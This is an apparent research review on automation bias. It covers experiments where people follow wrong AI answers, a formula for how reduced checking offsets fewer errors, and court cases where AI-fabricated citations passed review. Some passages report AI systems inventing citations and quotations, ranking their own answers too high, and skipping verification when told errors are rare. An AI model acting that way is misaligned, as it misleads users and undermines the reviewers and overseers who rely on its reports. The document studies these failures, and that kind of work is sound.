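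The third experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback together. People in one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often, 92.2% against 87.6%. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, which is closer to calibrated reliance than distrusting all advice would be.

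Payment and feedback also made people much better at working alone, though. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| | Control group | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant (one question per person) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With wrong advice, the control group scored about 12 points lower than when working alone, and the motivated group about 19 points lower. The difference between 12 and 19 could be chance, since each person answered only one question alone. The motivated group scored higher when working alone, but the results give no sign that wrong advice lowered its scores less. The design also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the immediate feedback on each error, which people who use chatbots at work rarely get.

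Across the experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to resist them.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People, like models, can decline to answer when they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how a model's answer affects that choice. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants typed their answers and could always say that they didn't know.

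The researchers picked these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. The questions are about small details that seldom appear in writing, so a model trained mostly on text has little to go on. One question was what car Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and the correct answer is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. Step 3.5 Flash answered that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical and resourceful nature. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also got this question wrong, but they were often right on the others. The experiments therefore show how people behave when AI gives them wrong answers nearly every time without warning, but they don't estimate how often AI misleads people.

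The table shows the share of answers that amounted to "I don't know", first for people without AI advice and then for people with it. Where money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% → 6% | Not tested |
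| 1b | Stored answers, on request | 44% → 3% | Not tested |
| 2 | On request, with confidence ratings | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | On request, with reminders of any payment rule | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | Automatically, with the same reminders | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

The most quoted results come from different experiments. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in experiment 1b. Accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% in pooled data from groups with no money at stake. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9, on a scale from 0 to 100, in experiment 2. Only 17% of the answers without AI were "I don't know" there, perhaps because being asked to rate each answer encourages people to guess.

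In Experiment 2, people judged their knowledge of the films reasonably well without AI but were overconfident with it. Without AI and with no money at stake, they were right 28% of the time, and their average confidence was about 30. With AI, they were right 10% of the time, and their confidence was about 76.

In experiment 3, people with AI did somewhat better when money was at stake. They asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when no money was at stake, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Money also increased "I don't know" answers by roughly similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect with AI. These answers were still far less common among people with AI.

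The payment rule is the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 1 point per error, under which answering raises the expected score only if one is more than 50% sure. Based on the averages in experiment 3, people would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI advice and about 3 cents without it, compared with nothing if they had typed "I don't know" every time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people's reliance on it can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Relying on it usually turned out badly, but the decision to do so may still have been sensible. The participants didn't know that the researchers had selected the questions, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. A person whose chatbot has been right about most films could reasonably expect it to be right about this one. If she thinks there is a 76% chance that it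 is right, she should answer even with money at stake. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right. It probably does, since participants have little way to tell whether the advice they are getting is usually right or usually wrong.

The marking may also exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The list of acceptable answers for Monica's vehicle includes "a car", so someone who remembered only a car would be marked correct, while someone who copied "Fiat 500" from the model presumably would not. Some of the AI group's errors may therefore come from people who would have given a vague right answer but took a precise wrong one from the model. Vague answers were acceptable on only some of the questions, so this is unlikely to explain a fall from 27.5% to 9.2%. Such errors are still a real harm, because they are more misleading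 than the vague answers would have been.

In experiment 4, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, much as a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. People answered "I don't know" about as rarely as when they had to request the advice, so the decline in that answer doesn't depend on people choosing to consult a machine.

### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial in Pakistan shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. Doctors may also make mistakes after reading a wrong recommendation from a respected colleague. If they would do so just as often, the fact that the recommendations in the trial came from a computer doesn't explain the doctors' mistakes.

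Testing this objection requires a group that reads the same wrong recommendations under a human name. Suppose, with invented scores, that doctors average 62% on the altered cases when they think the advice came from ChatGPT. If they also average 62% when they think it came from a senior colleague, the objection is correct. If they average 75% with the colleague's name on it, then 13 points of the drop in their score come from deference to the machine. The researchers would also need to test both labels on correct advice, to see whether doctors rely on the machine too much or just follow its advice more often, including when it is right.

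None of the main experiments included a group that received wrong advice from a person. Both arms of the Pakistani trial received advice from ChatGPT, and the other two teams compared people who had AI with people who had no adviser. A study from the MIT Media Lab comes closer. According to Digital Health Insights, participants rated answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them, and they preferred the AI's answers even when these contained errors. Because the source was hidden, this preference must come from the text and not from a belief about computers. But the study included no wrong answers by doctors, so it can't show whether a doctor's errors would have been as persuasive in equally good prose.

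Marcoccia and colleagues respond indirectly, by comparing the film participants with people in older research on advice. Those people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's, even when going halfway would have been more accurate. The film participants seem to have deferred far more. The comparison is weak, though, because people in advice experiments usually start with their own estimate, while many of the film participants had no idea of the answer.

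The objection is right about what the Pakistani trial can prove, and the trial's title claims too much. The objection matters less to a hospital, because a wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much whether a model or a colleague misled the doctor. Doctors can also consult a model about every patient at any hour, so even if they trust it no more than a colleague, a modest error rate could still give them more wrong advice than colleagues would.

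### Professionals and the order of advice

Other experiments with health professionals also suggest that wrong advice does harm, and some included a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided, while correct ones reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. A tenfold rise in the odds would take someone from 50% accuracy to about 91%.

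According to the same paper, junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Dratsch and colleagues saw a similar effect of experience when they tested radiologists with simulated AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with moderate experience fell from 81.3% correct to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong, which was much closer to the beginners' result than to that of the most experienced group. Some years of practice may therefore give less protection than one would expect.

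The timing of the advice also seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Doctors deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. A doctor who hasn't yet reached a diagnosis may reason from the model's answer because they have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the model's reasons.

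*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier studies of doctors using language models mainly examined whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglected how its explanations affect decisions.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study with written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. The doctors must have missed or rejected some of what it got right. Doctors can therefore rely on a model too much in one experiment and too little in another, and a single figure for "trust in AI" would hide this.

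### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue that researchers often conflate scepticism, verification and reliance. Analysis Group (2026), the consulting firm where O'Laughlin works, summarises their definitions. Scepticism is recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking. Verification is using one or more sources to check it. Reliance is using the response in a decision.

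Trusting an answer, checking it and using it can each occur without the others. A student may doubt a date from a chatbot but use it without checking because her essay is due in ten minutes. An accountant may have no doubts about a figure but check it because her firm requires it. A patient may distrust a chatbot's advice so much that he wrongly ignores it without checking.

The experiments mostly measure reliance. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and their pooled analysis counts every wrong answer that someone followed. But the answer a person submits doesn't show how much they scrutinized it. Someone who worked through the notebook question, made the usual mistake and found that the assistant agreed would count as having surrendered, despite an honest attempt to check the answer. Shaw and Nave's figure of 73% is therefore best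 read as a rate of reliance on wrong answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues say they didn't record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere. Their participants' confidence ratings give some evidence about scepticism, since a person who is 76% sure of an answer presumably has few doubts about it. The MIT participants rated texts, which shows what they thought of the answers but not what they would have done with them. The best measure of verification so far comes from Ding and colleagues' chatbot study, where people hovered over a citation in about 10% of the answers that had any.

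This gap matters for preventing errors. People who don't doubt a wrong answer need a reason to doubt it. If they have doubts but don't check, more warnings will probably achieve little, and checking has to become quicker or compulsory. Skitka's participants kept following wrong instructions although the word "Verify" appeared beside each one, which suggests that they lacked more than doubt. Researchers can't distinguish between these problems if an experiment records only the final answer.

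### From planted errors to ordinary use

These experiments have a good deal in common, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Share of the advice that was wrong | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Planted errors in 3 of 6 cases | The same advice without planted errors | Score of 73.3%, against 84.9% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half | No assistant | 31.5% right when it erred, against 45.8% |
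| Marcoccia and colleagues, no money at stake | Nearly all | No assistant | 9.2% right, against 27.5% |

Good current models are wrong on everyday questions far less often than the assistants in these experiments. Researchers need many errors because they have each participant for only a few minutes, and an assistant that failed once in 200 answers would give them almost nothing to measure. The results could understate or overstate how gullible people are. Someone who meets several bad answers in a row may become suspicious, which would make people look less gullible than they are. But participants usually answer questions chosen to be difficult for them, which could make them look more gullible. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, used 30 two-choice questions. People working alone got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing, though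 their average confidence was 64%. A professional working in her own field would usually have more knowledge to check a wrong answer against.

The errors also differ from natural ones. Qazi and colleagues wrote theirs into the recommendations, and Shaw and Nave instructed the model to make a particular mistake. Only the film experiments used falsehoods that a model had produced on its own, and the researchers chose the questions. Nobody in these three projects counted how many errors people let through in a model's natural mix of right and wrong answers. That would require far more answers and someone to check whether each one was true.

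The stakes were also low. The largest direct payment for a right answer was 20 cents, and the doctors' patients were fictional. People may take more care when an error could injure someone or end a career. The closest evidence from real work is from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with actual patients. In that trial, software did little better than chance at identifying from a doctor's notes whether the chatbot had assisted with that patient. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, and they regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text.

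This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the doctors were prone to automation bias. If the chatbot's assessment mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look alike however much the doctors relied on it. A few harmful errors among many ordinary cases would also hardly change the overall pattern. To detect automation bias, the researchers would need to find the cases in which the chatbot was wrong and see what the doctors did in them.

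Finally, each of these experiments lasted a single session, while complacency is thought to develop over weeks of good results. Most people who took part in 2025 or 2026 had probably used a chatbot before, however, and the trust they showed on the first question may have come from that experience. Shaw and Nave ask whether trust would grow or shrink with repeated use, and whether people would learn to recognise the errors. Both depend on whether people find out that an answer was wrong. The film participants never did, and outside a laboratory a user may not find out until someone else checks the work.

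## How fewer checks offset fewer errors

How many false answers end up in finished work depends on three quantities: the model's error rate e, the probability c that someone checks a false answer, and the probability d that the check finds the error. The share of answers with an undetected error is then:

u = e(1 − cd)

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how the formula behaves. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 10% of them are false. Its users check 80% of the answers and find 90% of the errors in those they check. They find 72 of the 100 errors and miss 28. A new version cuts the error rate to 4%, but its users trust it more and check only 20% of the answers. They find about 7 of the 40 errors and miss 33. If they had kept checking 80% of the answers, they would have missed only about 11.

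Strictly, c is the share of false answers that people check, which may differ from the share of all answers they check. The specialist in the earlier example felt uneasy about 30% of false statements and 3% of true ones. If she checks only when uneasy, she checks about 8% of everything she reads, but c is 0.3. The formula also assumes that people correct every error they find and don't make any right answers wrong.

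### How much a model has to improve

If all checking stops, every error passes. Fewer errors will still pass than before if the error rate falls by more than a factor of 1/(1 − cd), with c and d at their old values. In the example this factor is 1/0.28, or about 3.6, so without any checking the model would have to be wrong less than 2.8% of the time. With checking at 20%, the required factor is 0.82/0.28, or about 2.9. The error rate fell from 10% to 4%, a factor of only 2.5, so more errors passed.

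The factor depends heavily on how good the old checking was:

| Old checking | Errors that passed, out of 100 | Improvement that outweighs losing all checks |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.8, d = 0.3 | 76 | 1.3 times |
| c = 0.8, d = 0.9 | 28 | 3.6 times |
| c = 1, d = 0.95 | 5 | 20 times |

The top row may be closer to some real workplaces than the middle one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and had doctors review them. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. When checks find so few, a modest improvement in the model removes more errors than all the checking does.

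Better models therefore make the problem worse only if the old checking worked well, people give up much of it, and the model improves only moderately. Even when fewer errors get through overall, each remaining error can become more likely to go uncaught. In the example, 28% of the old model's errors passed, compared with 82% of the new model's. A person who receives a colleague's AI-assisted report has less reason than before to assume that somebody has already caught any mistakes in it.

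### Why checking might fall as errors do

Some reduction in checking makes sense, and a simple model by Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows how it could cancel the improvement almost exactly. A worker decides how many minutes to spend checking a draft. If it contains an error, she needs k minutes on average to find it, and her chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long she has looked. An error costs R minutes to repair if she finds it and L minutes if she doesn't. Another minute of checking is worth its cost as long as the probability that the draft contains an error she hasn't found is above:

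k/(L − R)

She stops at this point whatever the model's initial error rate. With k = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. She would check for about 12 minutes if the model were wrong 10% of the time and about 8 minutes if it were wrong 4% of the time. In both cases, 8 or 9 errors per 1,000 drafts would pass. A better model therefore saves her time but doesn't make her work more accurate unless its error rate is below 0.85%. Below that rate she doesn't check at all, so any further improvement in the model reduces the number of errors that pass.

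This result assumes that she plans her checking time in advance. If she instead stops at the first error she finds, the better model does slightly worse. When the model is wrong 2% of the time, 0.84% of drafts go out with an error, compared with 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time. The share rises much more only if she overestimates the model's accuracy. If she thinks the model is ten times as accurate as it is, and still checks a little, ten times as many errors pass.

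In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), a better AI can increase the share of projects that end up wrong, even when workers judge the AI correctly. A worker has a fixed number of hours and wants to finish as many correct projects as possible. A wrong project earns nothing but does no further damage. As the AI improves, she spends less time reviewing each project and finishes more of them. Suppose setting up a project takes as long as fixing a faulty one does on average. By their formulas, if the AI's failure rate falls from 80% to 60%, the share of her projects that end up wrong rises from about 36% to 43%, although she finishes about 20% more correct ones. If she overestimates the AI, improvements over some range can even reduce the number of correct projects she finishes.

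The two models differ mainly in who bears the loss from an undetected error. Lijo's worker takes the full loss into account, while Qi and Wang's worker loses only her reward for that project. The second situation seems common in offices, where the person who finds the mistake is often not the one who skipped the check.

Paying people for accuracy becomes less effective as models improve. Suppose a worker earns a bonus for each correct answer and a check finds 90% of errors. Checking raises her chance of the bonus by nine percentage points when the model is wrong 10% of the time, but by only 0.9 points when it is wrong 1% of the time, so the bonus has to be ten times as large to motivate the same check. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to keep people checking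 grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero.

### Harder errors and more answers

So far d has stayed at 0.9, but a better model may make errors that are harder to find. Suppose that 75 of the old model's 100 errors were obvious and checkers found all of them, while the other 25 were subtle and checkers found 60%, so d was 0.9. If the new model makes only 15 obvious errors but still makes all 25 subtle ones, d falls to 0.75, even though the checkers are as good as before. With 80% of answers checked, 16 errors pass instead of the 11 that would pass at d = 0.9.

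Some evidence supports both parts of this explanation. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors of graded severity into scientific papers, and almost every AI reviewer found more of the blatant ones than of the subtle ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites research in which human inspectors missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rare, so d could fall just because there are fewer errors to find. Neither effect changes the limit of 3.6, which is already calculated for the case where nobody checks.

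Greater use can raise the number of undetected errors even when their rate falls. If people keep checking 80% of answers and 11 errors per 1,000 go undetected with the improved model, the total is back at 28 once they ask it 2,500 questions. The time they have for checking may not grow with use. A team that can check 800 answers covers 80% of 1,000 but only 27% of 3,000. With the better model, those 3,000 answers contain 120 errors, and about 91 go undetected. In this case, the share of answers checked falls because the workload grows, even if people trust the model no more than before.

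Longer answers create the same pressure. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a reader must check in a document that is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two. To be 80% sure that the document has no false claims when she finds none, she must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. The longer document takes eight times as much checking, even though the possible number of errors is the same.

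### Adding a second reviewer

Organisations often respond to missed errors by adding another reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and miss them independently, 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. But if the second reviewer checks only a fifth of the time because the first has already signed off, she catches 14% of the errors the first one missed. About 26% of all errors then get through, only slightly fewer than the 30% that would with one reviewer.

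Two diligent reviewers can also miss the same errors because they have the same weaknesses. If each misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, 9% of errors get past both when their misses are independent, and 19.5% do when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The crews in Skitka's flight simulator, who shared one screen and one aid, did not do significantly better than individuals.

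### Language models as checkers

A second language model can check every answer at little cost, which would keep c close to 1. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when different companies had built them. A model that checks answers by comparing them with its own will pass all these shared errors.

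*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation ρ between the errors of models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but ρ averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judgements from smaller open models, with a ρ of about 0.21, carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Mixing frontier and smaller models gave more independent evidence, though a majority vote of the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three frontier models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

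Models may also be lenient towards their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies failed to separate this bias from differences in quality, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. The medical study largely avoids this problem by comparing judgements of the same answer. But a model that ranks its own answer too high won't necessarily miss a false statement in it, so the result can't supply a value for d.

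Even when a model can find an error, it may not look for it. Liu and Gao asked models to audit computer code for security flaws using notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. False notes that a safety check was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Yet when the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it was able to catch most of both kinds.

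Lijo saw the same split between looking and finding when Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up the true figures, reviewed financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the correct error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. cd fell from 1 to 0.25, entirely because of a fall in c, since the model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. The instructions also stated the cost of a lookup and of a missed error, so the model was largely doing the arithmetic it had been given. But a company that configures an AI reviewer with an outdated error rate could get the same result.

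Sometimes a model detects an error and uses the wrong answer anyway, which violates the formula's assumption that people or programs correct the errors they find. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models suggested answers from outside sources. On some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected in a separate test. They also adopted wrong suggestions more readily when these matched mistakes they were already likely to make, so a checker may be least reliable at catching the errors of a similar model.

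A second model can still help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through eleven AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the gain came from using different systems. If the systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100 between them. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't measure false alarms, and somebody would have to read the 512 comments that the best system alone made.

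### Which quantities researchers have measured

Researchers have often measured e, though mostly on difficult questions. They have measured d by planting errors, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They know much less about c. The experiments with language models last a single session and mostly record whether people followed a wrong answer, which combines c and d.

The best records of checking over months come from software development, where websites log who reviewed each pull request (a proposed change to the code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Workload explains the drop in human review at least as well as growing trust in AI does. The number of pull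 requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, and pull requests by AI were no less likely than others to get a human review.

Open-source projects show a different trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of AI agents' pull requests that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human authors. But this share varies widely between samples. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in their data got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review where there was more evidence of automation, but weighting the data by contributor removed the gap between AI-assisted and other work.

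These logs record whether someone reviewed the code, but not how carefully they read it or how often the AI was wrong. To measure the offset, a study would have to follow the same people through several versions of a model, have experts identify the false answers, and record which of those answers people checked. None of the studies above does this, so the fall from 80% to 20% in the example remains a guess.

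## Cases in which fabricated output passed review

Court records don't show how often people check a model's output. But when a judge orders a lawyer to explain a false citation, the lawyer's answer sometimes reveals which checks the citation passed and why each check failed.

### Fourteen decisions that did not exist

On 20 June 2025, Steven Feldman filed a brief for the company Affable Avenue in a federal trademark case in New York. The brief cited 60 court decisions, 14 of which did not exist. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla tried to establish how the nonexistent decisions came to be cited.

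Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and vLex, a legal research tool with AI features, and had then put the brief through three rounds of automated review: he ran some of the arguments through vLex, used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and ran the brief through AI once more. He had given up a fuller database because of its cost. He could have used Westlaw and Lexis, the standard legal databases, at a bar association library, but he said he had no time to go there. He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself.

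Feldman's explanation of the errors changed. In June he told another lawyer that his tools had failed to flag them. In August he told Judge Failla that the automated review had probably introduced them, and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla found the second explanation incoherent. She accepted only that AI had invented the citations and that Feldman had not verified them, so his claim that he ran three rounds of AI review is unconfirmed. She said he would have broken the rules even if his whole account were true, because he had not read the cases.

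Joel MacMull, a lawyer for a second defendant, found the errors in two days. He was not Feldman's opponent, since his client was also asking the court to dismiss the case. He emailed Feldman a list of the faulty citations and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and wrote to the court, reporting at least 13 nonexistent decisions and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. He also pointed out that the brief had two largely identical introductions, which anyone who read the first few pages could have noticed.

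Feldman's next two filings had false citations too. In his response to the judge's order, he took a sentence from a law firm's article about an earlier ruling, *Mata v. Avianca*, and attributed it to the ruling itself. In a proposed reply brief, he cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, which did not exist as cited. The Himmelstein decision he meant appeared in his opponent's brief, on pages he referred to.

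Feldman sent the court a Google Scholar search to prove that his citation was real. The third result was a real case about credit reporting, with a similar name but a different citation.

Failla found that Feldman had acted in bad faith and, because of his conduct, entered a default judgment against his client. In October 2026 she also awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

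### Asking a model to check itself

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is the best-known early case of this kind. Damien Charlotin, in his online database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes how the plaintiff's lawyers in this suit against the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned these, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the fakes.

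A Louisiana order from May 2026 concerns a lawyer who made a similar mistake after an explicit warning. After learning that a filing contained invented quotations, the lawyer asked the chatbot to fix them and filed the result without reading it.

Software that searches real decisions is a more independent check, but someone still has to read what it finds. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, describes an example from *Dixon v. Cartagena* in *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations"* (2026). A lawyer opposing the entertainment company Roc Nation put quotation marks around 17 passages that did not match the decisions he cited. He said they were faithful paraphrases. He also relied on a citation-checking tool to accuse Roc Nation of 40 such errors.

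In one instance, the tool reported that a quotation did not appear in a Supreme Court decision called *Bridge*. Roc Nation replied that it had cited an older decision for the quotation and mentioned *Bridge* only because *Bridge* had later overruled that decision on another point. On this account, the search result was correct but the tool had looked in the wrong decision, and a person who read Roc Nation's sentence would have seen that. The judge then verified Roc Nation's quotations and citations for herself.

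### Reviewers who relied on someone else

In a matter that led to sanctions against an Illinois law firm in December 2025, the lawyer who drafted the filing relied on partners to review it. Lead counsel did not think checking the cases was part of his job. Several people read the filing, but apparently none of them thought it was their task to look up the cases, so another reader who made the same assumption would not have helped.

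A lawyer's signature can also appear on a filing that the lawyer never reviewed. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a long-running case in New York in which a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief carried his typed signature but contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Later motions included nonexistent cases and leftover prompts. A reader could have noticed these problems without a legal database, so it seems that no one read the papers carefully before they reached the court.

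After a lawyer files a false citation, opposing counsel and the judge can still catch it. Opposing counsel has a strong motive to look, and caught the fabrications in *In re Prince Global Holdings* (2026). When the fabrication is in the judge's order, the judge's check has already failed.

In Mississippi in 2025, fabricated output passed review and appeared in a federal judge's temporary order against the state's restrictions on teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. According to *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, the order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, misidentified parties, included invented extracts of legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people.

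The judge said that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have gone on the docket, but called the errors "clerical". Checking the draft against the case file would have exposed several of them, because the file should have contained the parties' names and the declarations. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the preliminary injunction and ordered the case transferred to another judge, saying that an observer might question whether the proceedings had been impartial.

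Dechert also reports that a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research. An order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist.

### Errors outside the courts

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the price of a $440,000 report for the Australian government. According to a news account quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, the report contained several errors and Deloitte had admitted using generative AI to help produce it. Deloitte corrected citations, reference list entries and a summary of a court case, *Amato*. The error in the summary was probably the hardest to catch, because the case was real. These errors survived whatever review the firm and its client carried out before publication. Unlike a court filing, a consultant's report has no opposing counsel to check it.

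In a correction that Willison reproduces, the New York Times said that a remark it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, was an AI-generated summary of his views. Such a summary may describe a politician's position fairly, so an editor who knew Poilievre's politics would have had little reason to doubt the quotation.

### Automation bias and the other explanations

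A false citation looks the same whether the lawyer trusted the software too much, ran out of time or did not care. The table lists the evidence that would point to each explanation.

| Explanation | What would point to it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The person had the time and means to check but trusted the software despite reasons for doubt | The Louisiana lawyer |
| Haste | A deadline ruled out a check that the person would otherwise have made | Feldman's first brief, on his own account |
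| Ignorance | The person did not know that models invent sources | Some people who represent themselves |
| Cost | The person could not afford a reliable database | The first filing in *Mata* |
| Bad faith | More fabrications or false explanations followed a warning | Feldman's later filings |

Even the closest examples are uncertain. The Louisiana lawyer may just have been in a hurry. The Illinois drafter trusted colleagues rather than a computer, so that case fits none of the rows well. However, relying on a review that never happens has much the same effect as relying on a machine.

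Ignorance probably matters most among people without lawyers. They account for 64% of the British cases in barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) and 83% of a set of Canadian decisions described in Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Cost matters too. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University, whom Willison also quotes, finds it unsurprising that they turn to free or cheap AI tools when most people can't afford a lawyer.

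Lawyers are less likely to be unaware of the risk. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a court in Mississippi disqualified counsel in December 2025 over a filing made with the chatbot Grok. Charlotin notes that the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, although the attorneys had attended professional training.

Cost does not explain every lawyer's failure to check. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. Her submissions cited nonexistent cases, invented paragraphs in real judgments, and real judgments that contradicted her arguments. UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants* reports that the court found some references had not been checked at all. Even a quick search of HUDOC, the court's public database,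 would have exposed many of the errors.

Failla rejected the account that best fits automation bias, in which Feldman accepted an automated checker's changes without looking at them. That would have been a clear commission error. Failla found instead that Feldman knew, or was aware of a high probability, that using AI as he did would produce false citations. That alone doesn't rule out automation bias, since Skitka's participants knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. But nobody told them during the flights which instructions were wrong, whereas Feldman had a list of his false citations before he filed the next two papers.

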